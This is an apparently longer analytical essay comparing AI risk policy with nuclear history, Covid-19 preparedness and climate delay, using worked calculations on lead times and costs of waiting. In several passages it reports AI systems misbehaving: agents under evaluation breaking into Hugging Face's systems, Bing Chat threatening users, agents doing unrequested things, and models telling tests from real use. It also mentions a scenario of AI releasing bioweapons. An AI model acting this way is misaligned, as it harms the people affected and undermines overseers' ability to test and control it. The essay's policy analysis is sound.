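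Resilience works well against harms that a society can survive and learn from. It is much less useful against the danger that Russell and Bostrom describe, because a society could not recover from a superintelligence that had permanently taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with time to adapt. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on the same disputed forecasts as the wider debate over AI risk. Resilience also calls for action before the first disaster, because hospitals, banks and power companies need time to strengthen their systems.

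### Rival policies from one comparison

People have used the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons to argue for conflicting policies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared the two when arguing that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson used Amodei's comparison against him, writing that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have every incentive "to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026).

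In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith accepts the argument that a state can enforce its laws only if it is stronger than any private force within its borders. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Smith thinks they should expect governments to seize some form of control. His conclusion follows if the industry's forecast is right and a company could use such a system against the state.

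Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than like a bomb. The Industrial Revolution made chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually nuclear weapons possible, yet free societies restricted particular weapons and uses rather than giving their governments command of every factory. Patel wants similar laws for AI, including laws against government surveillance. He also points out that the Pentagon could have bought from Anthropic's competitors, whereas a government facing the only maker of nuclear weapons would have no other supplier. He agrees that a company should not be private if it gained an insurmountable lead in building robot armies and superhuman hackers.

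The history of industrial weapons is less reassuring than Patel suggests. Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, and in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead. A ban on harmful uses also restrains only people, so it offers little protection against an AI system that acts against its users' wishes. But Patel's comparison answers Thompson and Smith on the narrower question of who should own the technology, because it shows that a state can regulate the dangerous products of a general-purpose technology without taking over all of it.

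Gibbons uses the nuclear comparison to warn against concentrated power of any kind. The American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and members of Congress have proposed limiting this authority. The heads of a few AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. She sees nuclear history as a reason to spread such decisions among more people, which giving the president control of AI would not do.

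A third policy, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres, and would therefore hold back. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* identifies detection as a difficulty. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the result. The first superintelligence will leave no such physical trace, so rivals might attack a project that was nowhere near success, or wait until sabotage could no longer work.

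These policies conflict. International control requires rivals to open their data centres to inspectors, but a government that has taken over its AI companies for military purposes will want secrecy. Deterrence requires data centres to remain vulnerable to attack, which gives every country a reason to hide or defend them. Showing only that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons does not give a reason to choose one of these policies over the others.

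### What survives the differences

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that their writers often use the comparison for concepts that describe competition between states, which does not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

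Hatz's second use is as a warning. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it looked like an attempt to make American superiority permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way. Chip controls run by a few rich countries are open to this objection. The third use is to make ambitious proposals respectable. In 1946 the only country with the bomb offered to give it up, on conditions, so nobody can dismiss an international monopoly on dangerous AI as too radical for governments to discuss. But the offer failed, so it gives little reason to expect such a proposal to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that it was a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

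Hatz's distinction is a reply to critics who reject every use of the comparison because AI is software or because companies build it. Those differences are reasons not to copy the IAEA, but they have little bearing on when to act, and some are reasons to start sooner. Nobody can take back a published model, so any control over its spread has to come before release. Treaty inspectors will also need tests that do not yet exist. Röhrlich points out that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority.

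The objection that AI is general-purpose counts against one form of early action, limits on chips or training. These would hold back medicine, science and ordinary business as well as weapons, which raises *C*, the cost of acting early. The objection hardly affects the cost of safety research. Easy copying also counts against such limits if the controls leak so badly that *q*, the probability of catastrophe after early action, is no lower than *p*. Only the dispute over the risk itself threatens the case for every kind of early action, since a negligible danger would require no preparation. Yet Afina and Lewis, who raise that dispute, still recommend staged release of AI products, audits, risk assessments and an international scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and they would begin this work before experts agree on the danger.

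Countries can also borrow from nuclear regulation without a treaty. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Several works in Hatz's review take nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, as their model. Under their proposals, a developer would have to demonstrate that its system kept certain risks below a preset limit, report accidents and near-misses, and carry insurance for catastrophic harm. These rules don't depend on a rival's consent or on a scarce material like uranium. Patel fears that a government would abuse such powers, because officials could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" to cover a model that criticised their policies. Nuclear regulators have less room to do this because they can state many of their limits as radiation doses and failure rates, but nobody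 has agreed on comparable units for AI.

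## Covid-19 and the case for preparing before an outbreak

People who argue for early action on AI cite Covid-19 mostly as a failure that should not be repeated, whereas they usually look to nuclear history for something to copy, such as a treaty or an inspectorate. They draw two arguments from the pandemic. The preparedness argument is that governments neglected cheap precautions despite years of expert warnings and are now treating AI the same way. The "February 2020" argument is that exponential growth looks harmless until shortly before it overwhelms people, so the normality of daily life is no evidence of safety. Either argument can be right without the other, since governments may be unprepared for a slow danger or ready for a fast one.

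### Krakovna's argument

In the pandemic's first months, Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) argued that most governments had failed to use the same advantages against Covid-19 that make a slow AI takeoff seem safer: time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

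Her example of failing to learn is SARS, a related coronavirus that health agencies contained in 2003. The agencies did learn from it, but some of those lessons fit the new virus poorly because people without symptoms could spread it. (She also says the new virus was more virulent, which is wrong if she means deadlier, since SARS killed about one in ten of its known patients.) Similarly, more advanced AI might differ from earlier systems in ways that make previously successful methods fail.

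Western governments had at least a month of clear warning while the epidemic spread in China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI, because masks were a cheap precaution against a danger that everyone recognised and could picture.

Agreement also came late. On 4 February 2020 a friend asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how worried to be about the new coronavirus. Two minutes later Aaronson replied that the risk from ordinary flu was "much much greater", though the virus was worth watching. He reprints the reply in *On “armchair epidemiology”* and calls it strictly correct. It was correct about the risk that week, but it was no guide to the risk in April. As Krakovna observed, people who dismiss a danger at this early stage seem prudent, while those who want to act seem to be panicking.

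Institutions have done somewhat better than Krakovna's essay suggests. South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015. It then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency, and early in 2020 it was testing far more widely than most countries. A later comment under the essay also notes some improvement during the pandemic. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of "cancelling Christmas", but governments generally reacted faster to Omicron a year later. So institutions can learn, mainly from disasters they have suffered themselves. Learning this way would help little with AI if the first severe failure could be one from which nobody recovers.

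### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, argued in a published reply that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus was absent until late 2019 and then everywhere, but in a slow takeoff AI systems improve gradually all over the world. He also expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of careful data collection to establish that Covid-19 was worse than seasonal flu, and many people saw nobody ill around them. Most of its victims were old, and he thought the public privately cared less about old people.

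Krakovna answered that the response after January 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, but the poor preparation before then, even after swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, resembled a slow one. She agreed that AI would be highly visible but doubted that this would persuade people that much more powerful systems were coming. Someone with a well-behaved robot at home might conclude from its good behaviour that the people worried about AI were wrong. She granted that, unlike AI capabilities, the severity of epidemics does not increase steadily, and said that she was not very confident in the analogy.

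Six years later, AI progress is visible, as Barnett expected. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) describes the shock among mathematicians when OpenAI published more than 700 papers that solved hundreds of open problems. But this visibility has not produced agreement on what to do. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, September 2026) reported that companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for, while governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". That fits Krakovna's expectation, although slow drafting can also be a sign of care.

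Another commenter objected that most institutions acted on Covid-19 within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick in an AI takeoff that lasted years. He added that researchers hope to prevent dangerous AI from being built at all, whereas health agencies had to limit the damage from a virus already circulating. Krakovna replied that governments could have done more to prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. The point about time is harder to answer, but the commenter weakened it by noting that AI may never produce the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in March 2020.

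### Did preparation help?

The argument for preparedness depends on better-prepared countries faring better in an outbreak. Researchers could test this with Covid-19 because the Global Health Security Index had graded the preparedness of 195 countries in October 2019, weeks before the outbreak. Two American institutions, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand thirty-fifth.

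By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded roughly 2,500 Covid-19 deaths per million people, South Korea about 110 and New Zealand about 10. The United States had scored high on the index because of its laboratories and plans, but the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control were faulty, and federal rules kept other laboratories from quickly using their own. The index had recorded some of the country's weaknesses, ranking it 175th for access to health care, but the overall score hid them.

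Comparing a few countries can mislead, since New Zealand is an island and countries differ in how old their populations are and how fully they count deaths. Larger studies disagree about whether countries with higher preparedness scores did better. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues, writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, adjusted for age and uncounted deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, though the United States remained an exception.

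A stock of masks and a working test would still have saved lives, so these results do not refute the preparedness argument. They do count against relying on formal measures alone. A government could set up an AI safety institute, publish an emergency plan and score well on an index of AI readiness, then fail to use the institute or the plan when a minister had to make an unpopular decision. Pandemic planners also knew in 2019 which equipment they were short of, but AI specialists have not agreed on any comparable safeguard against a loss of control. A government that wants to prepare for one therefore has to fund research before it can stockpile anything.

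### February 2020

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), asked readers to recall early 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later the whole world had changed. Shumer wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid-19. Ezra Klein had already compared AI to the weeks just before lockdown, and Sam Altman has made a similar remark.

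Shumer's essay is about AI's effect on work. He could describe software in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished, and he expected lawyers, accountants and analysts to have the same experience within one to five years. He advised readers to spend an hour a day using AI, save money and be wary of new debt. RealClearWorld (2026) objected that he didn't describe how AI would cause any harm other than job losses. That is a fair reason not to cite him in support of the claim that AI might kill everyone, which he did not defend.

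The mathematics behind the comparison is sound for a virus. Suppose a city of a million people has 2,000 free hospital beds. Ten people are infected on day 0, total infections double every three days, and one infected person in twenty needs a bed. For simplicity, nobody leaves hospital during the period.

| Day | Total infections | Beds in use | Share of beds in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 or 1 | under 0.1% |
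| 21 | 1,280 | 64 | 3% |
| 27 | 5,120 | 256 | 13% |
| 30 | 10,240 | 512 | 26% |
| 33 | 20,480 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 36 | 40,960 | 2,048 | 102% |

Three weeks in, 97 per cent of the beds are empty, and fifteen days later there are none left. If *d* is the doubling time, *H* the number of beds in use and *K* the number available, the time remaining is

*d* × log₂(*K* / *H*).

Doubling the number of beds therefore gives the city only three more days. If restrictions take two weeks to reduce admissions, the city has to impose them by about day 22 to keep its hospitals from filling up, even though the hospitals are then only 4 per cent full and the measure looks absurd.

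In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan objected that infections follow an S-shaped curve rather than growing exponentially forever, because a virus runs out of people to infect. He expected AI's effects on daily life to form a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He is right about the virus, but growth that eventually flattens can still do damage first. In the example, the beds run out when only 4 per cent of the city has been infected. His observation about bottlenecks is more useful. During the pandemic almost anyone could fall ill at any time, whereas better coding software has little effect on a surgeon whose patients still want a human to operate.

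Altman's experience supports Coogan here. In August 2026 he recalled expecting rapid disruption after GPT-4's release in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He said it did not come because "the economy just has so much inertia" and people kept buying from the same companies. He concluded that he and the rest of the industry had been too ambitious about timing.

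In a reply to Shumer published by *Fortune*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) accepted that AI was advancing fast but thought the comparison irresponsible. They wrote that referring to a disease that killed millions was bound to frighten people and would encourage panicked behaviour that had been poorly suited even to a pandemic. They pointed to a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him the right care. There is a real difference here, since nobody lost anything useful when a virus spread more slowly, while slower AI might leave some patients without treatment. This increases *C*, the cost of acting early, in the inequality given earlier. But Chilson and Frazier exaggerate when they group Shumer with people who want the public to become "preppers rather than creators", because most of his advice is to use AI more.

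### From growth to harm

Epidemiologists in February 2020 had more than a rising line. They also had a model that connected it to illness and death. Let *R*₀ be the number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune, and *s* the share of the population that can still catch the disease. Each patient then infects *R*₀ × *s* others, and the epidemic shrinks once this number drops below 1. If *R*₀ is 3, that happens when fewer than a third of people remain susceptible. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share *z* who are eventually infected satisfies

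*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*),

which gives about 94 per cent. If the disease kills one infected person in 200, about 4,700 people in the imaginary city will die. Estimates of these quantities were rough in early 2020, and people do change their behaviour in an epidemic. But every step from growth to harm was known, and so was the effect of a precaution, since fewer contacts mean a lower *R*.

A rising AI capability score supplies only the first step. It may show how fast systems are improving at mathematics or programming, but it doesn't include a count of harm, like *H*, or a known limit, like *K*, beyond which people lose control. Even the doubling time is doubtful, because doubling a test score has no fixed meaning outside the test, whereas doubling infections means about twice as many patients.

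Bregman writes that the forecasters who did best over the past decade assumed exponential progress would continue, while prominent sceptics kept predicting its end and were wrong. This track record is good evidence about AI capabilities and a reason to hesitate before betting on a sudden halt. But he also asks why the world still feels fairly normal, which shows that capabilities and their effects on the world have been only loosely connected so far.

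The closest thing to an epidemic model for AI is the idea that AI systems could help build better ones, which would speed up the next round of improvement. Bregman reports that Anthropic's AI led 26 per cent of the company's AI research tasks in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. This feedback has been measured, so it deserves more weight than an analogy with a virus. But it only describes how capability grows. Whether the resulting systems would escape control depends on their aims and the safeguards around them, which the growth rate doesn't measure.

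### The opposite lesson

Critics of pandemic policy also draw a warning from Covid-19, against emergency thinking. In January 2026 the Brownstone Institute, which opposed lockdowns, published Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. Bate wrote that the pandemic had shaken his trust in institutions more than his trust in technology. In his account, governments relied on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing, let emergency measures become lasting policy, and rarely admitted error when the evidence changed.

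Bate's argument about AI runs as follows:

1. When officials believe that the stakes are existential, they are rewarded for decisiveness and punished for admitting mistakes.
2. They seldom give up powers that they acquired in an emergency.
3. Only governments and international bodies could impose strict limits on AI.
4. Fear of AI could therefore leave people with permanent state control over computing, research and information, and this might be harder to undo than the technology.

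He does not deny that AI is dangerous, and asks only that people examine the proposed guardians as carefully as the machines. Other writers go further. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can handle any threat from AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, places AI in a series of panics that "have proven to be wrong". One of its examples is a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which it contrasts with 7 million deaths from Covid-19. That figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than the comparison suggests.

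The history gives Bate's second premise mixed support. American officials expelled migrants under a public-health order from March 2020 until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had gone, the kind of persistence he fears. But governments lifted their lockdowns, often under public pressure, and many emergency laws had expiry dates. Legislators could put similar dates into emergency powers over AI, though an expiry date would be harder to apply to a control that has to stay in place to work, such as a permanent limit on large training runs.

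Bate trusts private companies more because he thinks liability, competition and reputation correct their mistakes. This is plausible for ordinary harms but fails for a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue. He also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect competition to lead some developer to cut corners. Lind's reliance on existing law has a similar weakness, because prosecutors and courts usually act after somebody has been hurt.

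Krakovna and Bate agree that institutions performed badly, and their complaints are more compatible than they seem. Governments that had neglected testing in January 2020 had few options in March besides closing schools and keeping everyone at home. South Korea, which could find and isolate cases early, never ordered a national lockdown. Preparation can therefore make drastic measures less likely, so critics of lockdowns have reason to want more of it. This argument doesn't justify restricting AI development, though. A government that halted development would be using the powers that worry Bate, and it would need better evidence than it needs to fund research or rehearse a plan.

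The pandemic also became a partisan dispute, and comparing AI to Covid-19 may make AI partisan too. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), the conservative commentator Gary Bauer suggested that Democrats were stirring up fear of AI to win the midterm elections, as he believed they had used the virus in 2020. He offered no good evidence for either charge. Still, readers who think of Covid-19 mainly as an excuse for government control will not see the comparison as a reason to prepare.

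### Base rates and engineered pandemics

Pandemics recur, and the loss of control over superintelligence has never happened. Counting only influenza and Covid-19, there were five pandemics between 1918 and 2020, or about one every 21 years. If that rate holds, the chance of at least one in a given decade is

1 − (1 − 1/21)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A health minister in 2019 could have used such a figure to set a budget. If a stock of masks would prevent £2 billion of losses in a pandemic, and pandemics arrive every 21 years on average, the stock is worth up to about £95 million a year. Officials cannot tell from the rate which outbreak will spread, and in 1976 American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. But an unused stock is a normal cost of insurance when the danger is certain to return.

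No one can do this calculation for superintelligence, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency and nobody has measured how much any precaution would help. Masks and hospital beds mostly reduce the loss once a pandemic has begun (*L* in the earlier inequality), but precautions against a permanent loss of control have to reduce its probability, since little could be done afterwards.

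Part of Krakovna's argument holds despite this difference. If governments neglected a danger that had a base rate and a known remedy, it is reasonable to predict that they will probably neglect one that has neither. But this does not show that neglecting the second danger would be a mistake, because Covid-19 was known to be possible, while catastrophe from superintelligence still has to be argued for. A sceptic could even use the example to argue that governments should finish preparing for the next pandemic before they spend money on a danger that may not exist.

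Covid-19 is a much closer comparison for a pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. Bregman retells a disaster from *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, in which an AI system releases biological weapons in major cities. A less exotic possibility is that a person uses AI to make or alter a pathogen. Once the pathogen was spreading from person to person, the same epidemic models would apply, and so would masks, tests, vaccines and disease reporting. The critics who called biological risk an unhelpful analogy for AI risk noted that AI policy lacks such institutions, but for this danger they already exist.

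However, the base rate from the five pandemics is a poor guide to how often people will try to cause one. Past attempts with biological weapons were small or unsuccessful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and is not known to have made anyone ill, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so neither attack could have grown as Covid-19 did. It is unclear how much AI helps with the steps at which earlier attackers failed. Attackers could release a pathogen in many cities at once, which would remove the month of warning that Western governments had in 2020.

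Preparing for an engineered pandemic is easier to justify than most early action on AI, because better masks and faster vaccines would also be useful against a natural outbreak or a laboratory leak, even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. These measures would not stop a superintelligence from escaping control, and they would help only a little against one that had escaped and could design its next pathogen to get around them.

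## Climate change and the cost of delay

Western governments acted late on climate change despite decades of warning, compared with about a month of clear warning about Covid-19. Advocates of early action on AI cite climate change mainly to answer people who think any danger from AI is too far off to worry about yet.

### Time to harm and lead time

Russell argues that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. He writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

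The latest safe year to start is the year of the harm minus the lead time. Suppose an asteroid is due to hit in 2069 and engineers can change its speed by one centimetre per second. Ignoring gravity, that moves it about 316 kilometres off course each year, so it needs about 20 years to drift by the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. If building the spacecraft and flying it there takes another 15 years, the lead time is 35 years and work has to start by 2034. If engineers start in 2044, only ten years are left for the drift and they need a push twice as strong. If they start in 2054, the spacecraft arrives in the year of the impact, too late to deflect the asteroid. Russell would start at once, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

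No one knows when superintelligence will arrive, so the decision about when to start work depends on the chance that the harm comes before the response is ready. This is P(*T* < *y* + *D*), where *T* is the year the harm arrives, *y* is the year work starts and *D* is the lead time. Suppose the lead time is ten years, and a planner thinks dangerous AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, a 30 per cent chance in the ten years after that, and a 60 per cent chance of arriving later or never. Starting now leaves a 10 per cent chance that the danger arrives first. Starting in ten years raises that to 40 per cent, even though the planner thinks the danger is probably more than 20 years away. Dafoe and Russell could therefore reject Etzioni's conclusion even if they accepted his dates.

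### What delay costs

Delay in cutting emissions makes climate change worse as well as using up time. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total they have ever emitted. Suppose a temperature target allows another 800 billion tonnes, and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, which is roughly the present rate. If emissions start falling now by the same amount each year, they can take 40 years to reach zero. If they first stay level for ten years, half the allowance is gone and they must then reach zero within 20 years. If they stay level for 15 years, they must then reach zero within ten.

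In the 1992 climate treaty, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, examines whether this precautionary principle obliges states to act on AI or merely justifies them if they do.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) write that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They judge that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared a Turing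 Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, who rejects fears of AI catastrophe. Their 23 co-authors include Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Some effects of delaying action on AI build up over time, as greenhouse gases do in the atmosphere. Companies release models that nobody can take back, and businesses come to rely on systems that a regulator might later want to restrict. Delay may also help in some ways, because safety researchers get better tools and more realistic systems to study. Climate policy similarly benefited from the falling price of solar panels, though the price fell largely because some governments had subsidised panels while they were still expensive.

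### Doubt as a tactic

Some of the delay in climate action was deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, to describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased research and argued that there was too little evidence to act. S. J. Green, who helped run such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

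Casper and colleagues show how alike such arguments sound by printing three statements with the subject blanked out and asking readers to guess which is about AI. A doctor made one statement to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another comes from a 1990 paper against climate action, and members of Congress wrote the third in 2024 to oppose a Californian AI bill. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

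Similar wording does not show that the doubts are mistaken, since a person who asks for evidence of an imaginary danger sounds just like one who is hiding a real danger. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. The AI industry also differs from the tobacco industry in what it admits. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) says that the leading companies acknowledge catastrophic risks from their products, and that many people suspect a marketing stunt. A company can profit both from impressing investors with the power of its systems and from asking legislators to wait for proof before they pass a particular rule. Its motives are a reason to seek independent evidence, but they do not show whether the danger is real.

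The paper is stronger on how evidence comes to exist. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. The *Challenger* shuttle, for example, had completed nine flights before it exploded. Policymakers who wait for evidence that developers have no reason to collect or publish may wait indefinitely.

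Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to move quickly on rules that produce information, such as duties to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. The paper lists 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government AI institute. Developers may object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

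### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit. It recommends no particular policy.

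According to the report, there is now robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. Researchers still rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies to assess risks from more capable future systems. Pre-release tests have also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. So waiting does not guarantee better evidence, and the most dangerous behaviour may be the hardest to observe.

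In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly had created the year before, called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggestions include tests in changing, realistic environments, better methods for inspecting models' internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would give policymakers more evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough. It makes sense to require less evidence when a measure imposes little burden and is easy to undo. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting duty in a year, whereas a ban on a class of models could hold back medicine or science until it is lifted.

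### What climate science has and AI lacks

Climate scientists can answer a demand for evidence far better than AI safety researchers can. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in 1859. Charles Keeling began a continuous record of the gas in Hawaii in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million, and the figure is now above 420. A simple formula links the concentration *c* to the eventual warming:

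warming = *S* × log₂(*c* / *c*₀),

where *c*₀ is the concentration before industry, about 280, and *S* is the warming from each doubling, about 3 °C. At 425 parts per million this gives 1.8 °C. The world has warmed by less so far, partly because the oceans heat up slowly and some other pollutants reflect sunlight. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer model to predict that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, and later measurements confirmed both.

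Nobody has a formula that links an AI system's size or test scores to the chance of losing control of it. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who call estimates of this risk meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

Oreskes and Conway point out that early research on global warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that these predictions led scientists to look for it. But the predictions came from physics that scientists had already tested in laboratories, so they had stronger support than most arguments about superintelligence do.

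Some steps in the AI argument now have supporting evidence. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the scientific panel's study of an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Researchers had long named three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. The incident shows that the mechanism can start, but not how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

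The lack of a tested model is a serious objection to policies that depend on a number, such as a permanent limit on computing power calculated like a carbon budget, but not to taking measurements. Keeling began recording atmospheric carbon dioxide before anyone could point to damage from warming, and climate policy later relied on his record. A register of AI incidents could be similarly useful, even if it showed that fears of AI catastrophe were exaggerated.

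### Working on the wrong technology

Another objection is that early work may not fit the technology that arrives. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared concern about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". LeCun has compared it to trying in 1925 to make long-haul passenger jets safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

Russell replies that nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He prefers to compare AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. His reply answers the suggestion that the danger is fanciful, but it does less to answer LeCun. People know that settlers will need oxygen whatever rocket they use, while the safeguards an AI system needs may depend on how it works.

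Passenger jets became safe partly because engineers learned from accidents. After two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue and engineers changed later designs. This method works when people survive to learn from the failure, and Russell and Bostrom doubt that they would in the case of superintelligence. But some of the preparation came before the jet. Britain appointed an inspector of air accidents in 1915, and the practice of investigating crashes later worked for aircraft that nobody had imagined at the time.

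Only some early AI safety research has proved applicable to later AI systems. Much of the theory that MIRI and others worked on in the 2010s concerned idealised agents quite unlike today's language models. But in 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two video clips looked better. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots to follow instructions.

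Ng made his remark in 2015, and faster progress has since weakened it. According to the UN panel's July report, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. The report also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a law that takes two years to pass would apply to systems that can handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when legislators began. Researchers can also now study agents that break their instructions, instead of guessing what form such behaviour might take.

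The objection still applies to detailed rules. Some laws and proposals select models by the computing power used to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, and from extra computing when a model is in use. A threshold based on training could therefore miss a dangerous system. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for registration, where a badly set one mostly means unnecessary paperwork. A threshold that decides which models a company may release needs to be much more accurate.

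### When waiting pays

Waiting can be the better choice even when a danger may be real. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, that it would then cause a loss of 1,000, and that acting now would cost 50 and prevent the loss. Suppose also that the truth will be clear in a year. If action then costs 60 and fails one time in five, the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × (60 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 26,

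which is less than 50. If late action fails three times in five, the expected cost rises to 66, and acting now is better. If acting now cost only 5, it would be better in both cases. Expensive restraint therefore has to meet a much higher standard than inexpensive preparation does.

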